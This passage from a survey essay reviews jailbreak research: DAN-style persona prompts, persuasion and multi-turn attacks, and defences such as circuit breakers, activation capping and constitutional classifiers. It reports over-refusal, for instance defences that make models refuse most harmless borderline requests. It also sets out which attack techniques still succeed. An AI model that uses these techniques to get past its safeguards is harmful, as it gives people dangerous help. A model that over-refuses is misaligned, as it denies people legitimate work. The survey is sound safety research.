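The first penalty reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The model then no longer has the internal state it would have used to write the rest of the answer, and it tends to break off or produce nonsense. The second penalty measures the distance between the old and new activations, which keeps the model's other behaviour close to what it was. Training begins with all the weight on the first penalty and ends with equal weight on both.

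This method does not need examples of jailbreak prompts, because it works on the answer. Across ten conditions, including plain requests and several attacks that require access to the model's internals, the average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. The success rate of jailbreak prompts written by people, the closest of the ten conditions to DAN, fell from 77.4% to 6.8% on Mistral and from 8.3% to zero on Llama. Even before the defence was added, these prompts worked less often on Llama than plain requests, which succeeded 12.4% of the time. The same was true of the November GPT-3.5.

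Circuit breakers add no computation to each answer, and scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. But on real conversations from the WildChat collection, over-refusal rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama. Zou and colleagues tested only single exchanges, not conversations in which a user builds up a character over many messages. They also found that training on cybercrime alone protected against other kinds of harm less well than training on broader categories did.

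#### A narrower repair

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) addressed one known attack, which rewords a request without giving the model a character to play. They first looked for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered when the attack succeeded but not when it failed. They trained multipliers to adjust the output of those heads, then trained the whole model to refuse with the multipliers in place. Finally, they removed the multipliers, leaving a model that had learned to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads.

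They compared the result with circuit breakers on four open models. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Attack success: original | Circuit breakers | ASGuard | Over-refusal: original | Circuit breakers | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 0% | 8% | 28.9% | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 47% | 8% | 12.9% | 13.1% | 70.5% |
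| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 36% | 19% | 70.5% | 71.1% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 20% | 9% | 43.5% | 43.1% | 69.2% |

With Park and colleagues' method, the share of harmless requests that Qwen refused rose from about one in eight to seven in ten. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the method as minimising over-refusal. General knowledge scores stayed almost the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase in refusals.

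Circuit breakers either stopped the attack but made the model refuse many harmless requests, or did little to stop it. The 84.8% refusal rate on Llama is also far above the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues reported. The two teams used slightly different versions of Llama, but the choice of test probably matters more. Every request in OR-Bench-Hard is close to the boundary between what a model should answer and what it should refuse, while most real conversations are nowhere near it. Someone planning a holiday would hardly notice the defence, but a crime novelist or a nurse asking about overdoses might be refused often.

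#### Keeping the model near the assistant

The only one of these internal defences designed around personas is activation capping, from Lu and colleagues. It uses their Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. Whenever an activation *h* falls too far from the assistant's end, the method moves it back to a set limit τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

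Here *v* is the axis, which has length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation lies along it. If the limit is 5, an activation at 7 stays where it is, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. An activation at 2 gives −3, so the formula moves it three units up the axis to 5.

The team chose the limit from a large sample of answers, some given by the assistant and others by the model in character. The best setting was the 25th percentile of that sample, close to the assistant's own average. They also had to apply the limit in several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings cut harmful answers by about 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence.

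None of those four tests involves writing fiction, which one would expect the cap to harm. Lu and colleagues found that asking for a particular authorial voice also moves a model away from the assistant, so a defence that pulls every character back towards a consultant could easily make a villain dull. In one encouraging case, Qwen still agreed to play the broker of inside information with the cap on, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused the unethical requests. This kept the character at least in outline, though a thriller writer might have wanted a broker who went along with the crime.

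The researchers regard using capping in a commercial product as an unsolved problem. They suggest that developers could instead use the axis to monitor a model for drift.

### Classifiers that judge the answer

A separate classifier can block harmful text before it reaches the user, without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

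The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers for every category, and the team multiplied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known kinds of jailbreak. They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's input. The other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate passes a threshold.

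An output classifier depends much less on the persona than a template detector does, because it checks the chatbot's response and doesn't need to recognise a persona such as DAN. Instructions for purifying a chemical contain the same steps whether ChatGPT gives them in its own voice or a character's. Changing the character's name or backstory, which had kept templates working through 2023, doesn't help evade the classifier unless it also changes the output.

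To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get detailed answers to ten weapons questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. They tried DAN-style templates and role-play, among many other methods. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that drew at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on all ten questions. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

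A later version, limited to chemical weapons, had far smaller drawbacks. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The success rate of machine-generated jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to under 5% on kinds of attempt that were not in its training. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so the overall figure understates the effect on people with legitimate questions about chemicals.

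Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers on a sample of the prompts their testers had written. Those prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference on these prompts, but many testers had rewritten the questions until they seemed innocent, which left a model little reason to refuse.

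#### What an output-only check missed

Judging an answer without its question can fail because the answer's meaning may depend on the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the older system by having the model disguise its answers or by hiding the request among harmless material. Two such attacks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find an attack that reduced accuracy less.

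Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the team looked for ways to run it on less traffic. In the final version, a check called a linear probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Zou and colleagues had tried a linear probe in 2024. In five tests on Mistral, it cut the average attack success rate from 80.6% to 19.0%, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%.

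| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The final system had only one in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but only about four would be expected in that many queries at the older system's rate, so chance could explain much of the difference. The combined results for the three newer systems are more convincing, with eight weaknesses where 18 or 19 would be expected at the older rate, although the team changed the questions and the payments partway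 through.

Over-refusal also fell less than a comparison with the 2025 figure suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt copy of the older system refused only 0.073%. Saving computing power was the larger achievement. Some users may still face more mistaken refusals than others, since the probe used alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a conventional classifier did.

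Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the system that ran two classifiers in sequence, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

All of these tests concern weapons, which few people ask about, so their tiny refusal rates are a poor guide to those for erotica or hacking. Love scenes and security questions are common, and many fall close to the line wherever a developer draws it. A fictional setting may also confuse the classifier, as it seems to have done in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

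A classifier cannot verify what users claim about their age or profession, so developers have turned to age checks for erotica and vetted access for security work. Both rely on evidence from outside the conversation.

### Monitoring accounts

A company can also look for misuse across many conversations and close the account responsible. Finding a new jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, a pattern that a check on a single exchange cannot detect. Cunningham's testers sent about 114 queries an hour on average. At that pace, the 30 hours it took to find the one serious weakness in the final system would mean about 3,400 queries, nearly all of them about weapons. Invited testers could keep going after the classifiers blocked them, and Sharma's team counted people as active only after three blocks. An ordinary customer who behaved this way would be easy to notice.

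Monitoring is much less effective against someone who copies a finished template, because that person may need only one attempt, and closing their account doesn't stop other people from using the template. Bans also work less well when it is easy to open another account, and they can't stop someone running an open model on their own computer.

The defence studies by Wallace, Zou, Sharma and Cunningham do not measure the effect of bans, so their results can't show how much monitoring would add. Monitoring errors could also do serious harm, because a mistaken ban cuts a novelist or a security researcher off from the service altogether, whereas a mistaken refusal spoils only one answer. People whose legitimate work looks like an attack from the prompts alone are most at risk of a mistaken ban.

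## Persona prompts against the models of 2025 and 2026

The DAN prompt has almost no effect on some newer commercial models, but it still works on others. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DAN, eight other attacks and the plain question on models released between 2023 and early 2025. Its 630 questions cover 76 types of crime, which the researchers checked against California and US federal law. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro graded every answer from 1, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 5, for highly detailed harmful information. The table shows average grades, so they can't be compared with success rates from other studies.

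| Model | Plain question | DAN | Automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters off | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Mistral 7B (open) | 2.1 | 4.4 | – |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B (open) | 1.2 | 2.9 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 1.2 | 1.7 | – |
| Gemma 2B (open) | 1.3 | 1.3 | – |

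DAN doubled GPT-3.5's average grade but left o1 and o3-mini at the bottom of the scale. The GPT-3.5 result is surprising because Shen and colleagues found that the November 2023 version resisted most templates. Tseng and colleagues don't give a release date for the model, so they may have tested a different version. Their DAN prompt was also fairly short, which may have affected the result because the November safeguard depended on a prompt's wording.

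Gemini 1.5 Pro gave almost nothing useful in reply to the plain questions, even with Google's adjustable filters off. With DAN, its average grade rose to 3.0, compared with 2.2 and 2.6 for the older Gemini 1.0 at two filter settings. The standard deviation was 1.6, slightly more than if all five grades had been equally common, so DAN often either failed outright or got a detailed answer. Gemini graded its own answers, but the StrongREJECT method gave a similar result, averaging 0.5 out of 1 with DAN and 0.0 without it.

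Another role-play prompt in the test gave the model an ordinary job instead of a rebellious character. It averaged 2.5 on GPT-4o, compared with 1.2 for DAN, but failed on o1. The prompt also contained other instructions, so the role may not explain the difference.

A model that resists DAN may still be easy to jailbreak in other ways. The attack in the last column, which uses a second model to rewrite each request repeatedly, averaged at least 4.5 on every commercial model in the table. The comparison favours this attack because it gets many tries at each question. But o1 and o3-mini clearly could produce the harmful answers, and their safety training had taught them to refuse only some ways of asking.

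A July 2025 paper reported that an automated search had found new personas that nearly eliminated refusals in GPT-4o-class models. However, a low refusal rate does not show that the answers were useful.

### How long expert testers need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. In May 2024 it found four widely used chatbots highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

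Some later models took far more work to jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the second took 40 times as much expert effort. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gave times for what appears to be the same pair. The first model took about ten minutes with an already public attack, and the second took more than seven hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric".

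The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. People who copied DAN from Reddit wanted much the same thing, a text that would work with any question. Finding a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models now takes an expert most of a working day. The ten-minute result shows that a user with the right public text could still get past a fairly recent model, although that text may not have been a persona prompt.

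The improvement is also limited to certain kinds of request. According to the summary of Davies's talk, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Developers have evidently focused mostly on the worst dangers, so these times are a poor measure of how hard it is to get a model to write something merely crude or mildly illegal.

AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours its experts once needed to find one may overstate how well those systems are protected.

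### From templates to persuasion

The DAN prompt used hundreds of words to describe a character, but more recent research has found that a few words of ordinary persuasion can also change a model's answer.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, three smaller models that can reason before they answer. The researchers asked the models for help in making six regulated substances. They used seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, such as deference to authority and liking for people who praise us. For each principle, they wrote pairs of prompts similar in length and tone, only one of which used the principle. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

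Persuasion raised the compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

The starting rate was 35.3% partly because Meincke and colleagues picked substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, which left room for wording to matter. Persuasion might have much less effect on requests that models nearly always refuse. Another model graded the answers by how much detail they disclosed, such as quantities and temperatures, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two people (a correlation of about 0.73). A detailed answer could still contain chemistry that doesn't work.

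An earlier experiment by the same team, on GPT-4o mini, had raised compliance much more, from 33.4% to 72.1%. GPT-4o mini doesn't reason before answering, but the request in that experiment, to insult the user, was also easier, so how much reasoning helps can't be determined by comparing the two. In the newer experiment, the models' reasoning sometimes included the observation that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models resist persuasion more, but not consistently.

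In the published examples, every persuasion principle except commitment fits into a single message. Commitment is people's tendency to act consistently with what they have already agreed to do, so its prompts rely on an earlier exchange in the same conversation. It had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. The researchers warn against ranking the principles, because the results depended heavily on how they turned each one into a prompt.

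### Attacks over several turns

Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has studied longer conversations on a larger scale. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. They also ran 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, in which the attacker could adapt to each reply.

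Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of the single prompts and 11.2% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. The rates were 2.7% and 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and 18.1% and 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5, a difference that the single-prompt results alone don't show.

Longer conversations worked less often than single prompts on Amazon's three Nova models, and on Nova Lite their success rate was 34.7 percentage points lower. The extra turns may not explain all of the advantage that longer conversations had on the other models, because the conversations differed from the 2,006 single prompts in more than length.

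Switching on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had an especially large effect, lowering the success rate of attacks over several turns by 44.8 percentage points in Conley and Chang's tests. Users of an app built on Grok usually can't tell whether its developer has switched reasoning on.

These tests ran the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, so the ChatGPT or Claude apps might have blocked some of the answers. Conley and Chang, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), conclude that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as filters and monitoring. Cisco sells that kind of protection, but AISI, which has no product to sell, also found weaknesses in every system it tested.

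Cisco's single-prompt results also need caution, because some of the successes may not have required a jailbreak. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice were among the models' weakest subjects, and Shen and colleagues had found in 2023 that models readily gave legal and financial advice without one.

In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story about Cisco researchers who had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They did so within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the restrictions. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, which matches the highest rate for any model in Conley and Chang's report. That report covered many subjects, so 88% is not necessarily the rate for questions about weapons. The article also reports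 over-refusal in the same field, saying that Claude blocked US Centers for Disease Control researchers during a hantavirus outbreak.

Conley and Chang cite a possible reason why templates have weakened more than conversational attacks. A meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues found that resistance to fixed attacks tends to rise with a model's general ability, while resistance to attackers who adapt is much less closely related to it. Davies's figures fit the second finding, since general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). DAN is a fixed attack, so better models may have come to resist it partly as a by-product of other improvements. Those improvements would do less to stop a person who changes tactics after every refusal.

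### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, vary widely in how they respond to DAN. In the tests by Tseng and colleagues, the prompt more than doubled Mistral 7B's average grade, but Google's Gemma 2B, the smallest model they tested, refused 86.7% of the questions with DAN and 92.4% without it. A model's resistance to a template seems to depend more on the quality of its safety training than on whether its weights are public. Gemma was much less resistant when another model rewrote the requests. In a separate test with a different grader, one rewriting attack brought both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B to an average grade close to 4.5.

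Attacks carried out over several turns of conversation also work on these models. Cisco tested open-weight models in November 2025 and found such attacks two to ten times as successful as single prompts, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025).

People who download a model can also change it, sometimes weakening its refusals by accident. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a model, or train it further, on legal questions. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned small open models on harmless material about maths, engineering, law and cyber security, using six training methods. They then tried five jailbreak prompts, with DAN and a short role-play instruction as separate conditions, and had a StrongREJECT classifier grade the answers.

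On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate across all the attacks was between 6.8% and 12.4%, depending on the training method and material. Vennemeyer and colleagues show the results for DAN in a graph, without a table of rates. After a little training on school maths problems, the six training methods gave similar results. With more training, DAN succeeded increasingly often on models given ordinary fine-tuning. Training on maths problems can therefore make an old persona prompt work better, even though the problems don't involve personas or harm.

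The team's averages fit this account less well. On the maths material, ordinary fine-tuning had the second-lowest success rate of the six methods, at 8.5%. A method designed to keep the model close to its original behaviour had the highest, at 11.5%, even though the researchers credit it with limiting the damage. The averages combine short and long training runs, which may hide the trend, but they still make it hard to say which method is safest.

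In the longest training runs, ordinary fine-tuning also changed Llama's apparent personality, and it more often chose answers typical of a narcissist, a psychopath or a manipulator. One of the methods the researchers recommend for resisting jailbreaks did not prevent this change, so a model can become better at refusing while its default personality changes.

People can get forbidden answers from an open model without a jailbreak prompt, either by removing the model's refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, or by downloading a model such as Dolphin. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

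A user who switches to an open model loses some capability, but not much. AISI, relying on outside data, put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. For someone with a suitable computer, a persona prompt is now mainly a convenience or a way to choose the style of the answer. It remains more useful to people who can't alter the model because they use it through someone else's website.

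### Whether these are still persona attacks

Most of the persuasion Meincke and colleagues studied did not involve a persona prompt. Some of their published examples assign the model a minor role, but both prompts in a pair include it, so comparing them does not measure the role's effect. The examples for authority and unity (a sense of shared identity) change who is supposedly asking, which is closer to a claimed identity than to DAN. Authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%, and unity raised it from 23% to 45%.

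Conley and Chang list role-play as one of the strategies in Cisco's conversations and mention attackers who adopt personas, but the conversations also include attackers who split a task into parts or reframe a refusal. A character that emerges over several messages can serve the same purpose as DAN without resembling the old template.

The persona template is arguably obsolete. DAN made no difference to o1 or o3-mini, which date from 2024 and early 2025, and in Cisco's tests fewer than 3% of single prompts of any kind succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4. AISI's experts needed hours to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended model in their comparison.

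The underlying weakness may also have survived in a less recognisable form. Personas suited to the question still worked on the open models that Lu and colleagues tested. Each message could also move those models away from the default assistant, so a conversation gives the user many chances to do this. In Cisco's single-prompt tests, one of the techniques that models resisted least was "Imposter AI", which appears to involve impersonation and may derive from the simulated AI prompts of 2023. DAN's success on Gemini 1.5 Pro also shows that progress at one company does not necessarily carry over to another.

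The evidence for the first view is stronger but narrower, showing only that a famous text stopped working on particular models. The second view is probably right that context can still outweigh safety training, but it is much less clear that the persona is responsible. A good test would be to run the same conversation with and without one. Cisco's results suggest that role-play has no special power, since the choice of strategy made little difference to the average success rate across models. The choice of model mattered far more. Within every strategy, the success rates for the most and least resistant models were at least 79.5 points apart.

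## Erotic content: what users sought and how the rules changed

WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations, is the best public record of what people privately asked ChatGPT for. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could publish what they typed. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of the users' messages, and 88.51% of the flagged messages were sexual, so about one in nineteen of all user messages was flagged and sexual.

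The tool would probably not flag a politely worded request for malware, so erotica may not have made up nine-tenths of all forbidden requests. WildChat is good evidence that many people wanted sexual text, but it can't show whether more people wanted that than wanted help with hacking.

### Jailbreak prompts in the logs

Zhao and colleagues also counted how often users pasted in the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts. At least three of the seven have names that refer to erotica or adult content, and these three account for 6,470 of the 9,845 uses. DAN had the most users, 531, but they used it only about four times each on average. The most popular erotic prompt had 211 users, who averaged about eighteen uses each. Many people may have tried DAN out of curiosity, while a smaller group returned to the erotic prompts for their output.

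The researchers counted a prompt as successful if either of two toxicity filters flagged the chatbot's reply. By this measure, the three erotic prompts succeeded 62% to 68% of the time and DAN only 16%. The measure works reasonably well for erotica, because a filter can recognise an explicit scene, but poorly for DAN, because a made-up prediction or a calm set of illegal instructions would count as a failure.

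Most people who wanted explicit text did not use any of these templates. For *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to label the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat and found sexually explicit requests in 57,724 (10%). The seven templates could account for at most 17% of those conversations, even if every use was in a separate, explicit, English conversation. Some of the others may have used less common templates. But opening requests for fiction in WildChat were typically long and specific, with a median of 103 words, and many users evidently preferred to describe the story they wanted.

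The 10% figure is probably too low as a share of conversations. Gupta and colleagues read 300 conversations themselves to check the model's labels. Of the conversations the model labeled explicit, 84% were, but it caught only 69% of all the explicit ones. Correcting for both errors gives about 12%, though the sample had too few explicit conversations to make this precise.

But 10% probably overstates the share of users who wanted erotica. Of the users who asked for fiction, 2% account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the team counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction in WildChat fell from 34% to 7.1%, and the share of explicit requests would presumably fall considerably too. The website may also have attracted people who wanted to test the chatbot's limits, because it was free and anonymous and lacked the usual caps on use.

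About nine in ten of the explicit conversations were also fiction. Nearly half of all the fiction was fan fiction, which reuses characters from existing books, games or films. Gupta and colleagues compare the requests to the tags on fan-fiction sites, which let readers search for a particular couple, mood and sexual act. With a chatbot, readers can describe the combination they want and get as many versions as they like. Among the ten most prolific users, 85% of the requests nearly repeated an earlier one. Such users may want the cliché and predictability that researchers often criticize in machine-written stories.

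OpenAI and Anthropic have far better data, but Gupta and colleagues note that both companies' recent reports on chatbot use do not mention erotic content. They suspect the companies included it in a broader category such as content creation.

### What people say in public

Sexual role-play was less prominent in public discussions. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examines Reddit communities for people with AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner over a long period. Sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships with chatbots. Companionship and romance were each the subject of about six times as many.

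This is weak evidence that the users had little interest in sex. Some of the forums prohibit explicit material, and people may not want to discuss their sexual habits with strangers. A post mainly about romance can also mention sex without being counted. WildChat's comparison with other collections also shows a gap between private and public behaviour. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share, OpenAI's tool flagged only 0.16% of the users' messages.

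*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) covers users of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play invented or borrowed characters. Some users complained that the characters kept turning innocent stories into sexual ones, and one warned others about a chatbot that had described coercive sex. But complaints that the characters weren't sexual enough were far more common. Character.AI had tightened its restrictions over several years, apparently because so many of its users were minors.

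When Replika, another companion service, removed erotic role-play, many users experienced it as a real loss, and the company reversed its decision. These users had not needed a persona prompt to get erotica, because the product they had signed up for was already a character.

### Why two tests disagreed about sexual content

Shen and colleagues ranked pornography as the third most vulnerable of their thirteen scenarios, with an average success rate of 76.1%. Yu and colleagues found explicit content the hardest of their six topics. Their prompts succeeded between 4% and 16% of the time, depending on the strategy, even though they counted any reply other than a refusal as a success.

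The results for each model explain much of the conflict.

| Model | Pornography questions, no template | Average template | Model's most effective template overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% | 83.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 85.0% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | 69.3% | 44.6% | 53.3% |
| ChatGLM | 68.0% | 73.0% | 98.7% |
| Dolly | 90.7% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Vicuna | 76.7% | 77.3% | 95.3% |

Without any template, the six models answered 76.8% of the pornography questions on average, slightly more than with one. The high ranking therefore reflects how often the models answered these questions anyway, and is almost no evidence of how well jailbreaks worked. On GPT-3.5, the sample of less famous templates got answers slightly less often (75.0%) than the plain questions did.

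The pornography questions were evidently mild. Shen and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to write questions that it could not answer under OpenAI's policy, but it then answered most of the ones about pornography. The example they print asks what the most extreme adult material on the internet is, which a chatbot can answer with a sober overview that isn't itself pornographic.

The tests of OpenAI's moderation tool support this reading. The tool is fairly good at spotting sexual text, but when the researchers applied it to GPT-3.5's answers to the plain pornography questions, it lowered the success rate by only two percentage points. It lowered the rate by 11.4 points for the average template and 34 points for the most effective one. The templates seem to have changed the answers themselves much more than how often the model answered. An attack success rate doesn't measure that change, though it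 may have been what users wanted.

With PaLM 2, by contrast, templates lowered the answer rate on pornography, as well as on lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice and economic harm. The template that worked best on PaLM 2 overall still got answers to at least 98% of the questions in the other four scenarios, but to only 53.3% of those on pornography, below the rate for questions asked without a template. A filter may have blocked replies that the templates had made more explicit, but the results alone can't confirm this.

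Yu and colleagues wrote their own 20 questions on explicit content and voted on which best fitted the topic. They probably chose more questions that asked for sexual text itself. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between model versions, as it seems to for other topics.

A small test of GPT-4o suggests how much the wording of requests could affect measured success rates. *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024) describes a test in which the model received each of several sexual requests 30 times. It accepted one mild request 90% of the time and refused one of the most explicit every time. A test made up equally of these two requests would give a success rate of 45%. The rate would be 81% with nine mild requests for every explicit one, and 9% with nine explicit requests for every mild one. Depending on the mix, sexual content could rank near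 the top or the bottom of a list of topics for the same model.

GPT-4o's limits were also inconsistent. It accepted a request describing a man's body in 26 of 30 attempts, but accepted the same request about a woman's body in only 2 of 30. The researchers interpret this as stricter moderation of sexual content about women. Whatever the reason, a team that happened to write more of its questions about women would conclude that the model was safer.

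The mildness of the questions could also help explain why two findings about GPT-3.5 seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of toxic replies in WildChat dropped sharply after June 2023, which they attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update of June 27. Yet Shen and colleagues found that templates worked nearly as well on the June version as on the March one. If the June version had become more likely to refuse sexual scenes, toxic replies in WildChat would have fallen, but Shen and colleagues' test would have missed the change because few of its questions called for such scenes. The people using the website may also have changed over the summer.

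### Fiction, real people and minors

"Sexual content" covers material that differs widely in whom it harms, if anyone, and whether it is legal. Sexual fiction for adults is legal in most countries. OpenAI restricts it by default but can relax the restriction for adults. The studies of demand mostly concern such fiction, though Gupta and colleagues group all explicit requests under one label, so their figure may include other material.

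Making sexual images of real people without their consent harms those people, who took no part in the conversation, whether the user tricked the model or simply asked. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit intimate content without consent, regardless of the user's age.

Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries, and OpenAI's rules also prohibit sexual writing about minors in every context, including fiction. Shen and colleagues left such material out of their tests, so their success rates for pornography don't show how easily a persona prompt would get a model to produce sexual content about minors.

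The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* describes measures against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026. One is a classifier that looks for signs of abuse in images, including computer-generated ones, and scores each image to help human reviewers. In early tests with partner organisations, it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number that showed abuse, so each flagged image was nearly twice as likely to be abusive. OpenAI offered the classifier free of charge to selected organisations at first.

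ChatGPT also shows a warning to users who ask for such material and directs them to services that help people stop harmful behaviour. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI suspends their accounts for 24 hours. But Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which relies on OpenAI's help pages, reports that suspension follows only in some cases and has no standard length. OpenAI can permanently close an account for repeated violations after a separate review. The measures apply to personal accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, but not yet to business and education accounts or to voice conversations.

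A company can close a user's account because of what the user asks for. A persona prompt doesn't offer an obvious way around this, because the user still typed the request, even if the character is supposedly free from the rules.

### An adult mode that did not arrive

In October 2025, Altman promised erotica for verified adults but distinguished this from making ChatGPT a pornography generator, Thubron reports. The change was due in December, but company executives later spoke of the first quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT's 'Erotic Mode'*. In early March the company postponed it again, and a few weeks later it put the change on indefinite hold.

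News reports give different reasons for the decision. Thubron stresses that OpenAI wanted to drop what it called "side quests", such as its video app Sora. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, says the company wanted first to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. Some staff worried about unhealthy attachment and about minors seeing sexual material. Investors reportedly thought the feature would bring considerable risk for little revenue.

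Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, was among those who spoke against the plan. OpenAI later dismissed her but said her opposition was not the reason.

OpenAI had also trained its models to avoid sexual conversations, and Android Authority reports that training them on sexual content proved difficult. The model has to learn to write a love scene between adults and still refuse one involving a teenager, even when the two requests differ by only a few words.

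In September 2026, nearly a year after Altman's announcement, A Crítica reported that people who asked ChatGPT for erotica still ran into the existing restrictions.

### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI planned to use two methods to tell adults from minors for an adult mode. Age verification asks the user for proof, while age prediction estimates the user's age without it. Press reports have put the prediction system's error rate at about 12%. If that rate applies to teenagers, the system would treat roughly one in eight as an adult. The system could also mistake adults for minors and place them under restrictions meant for children, so the 12% figure is of limited use without knowing which mistakes it counts.

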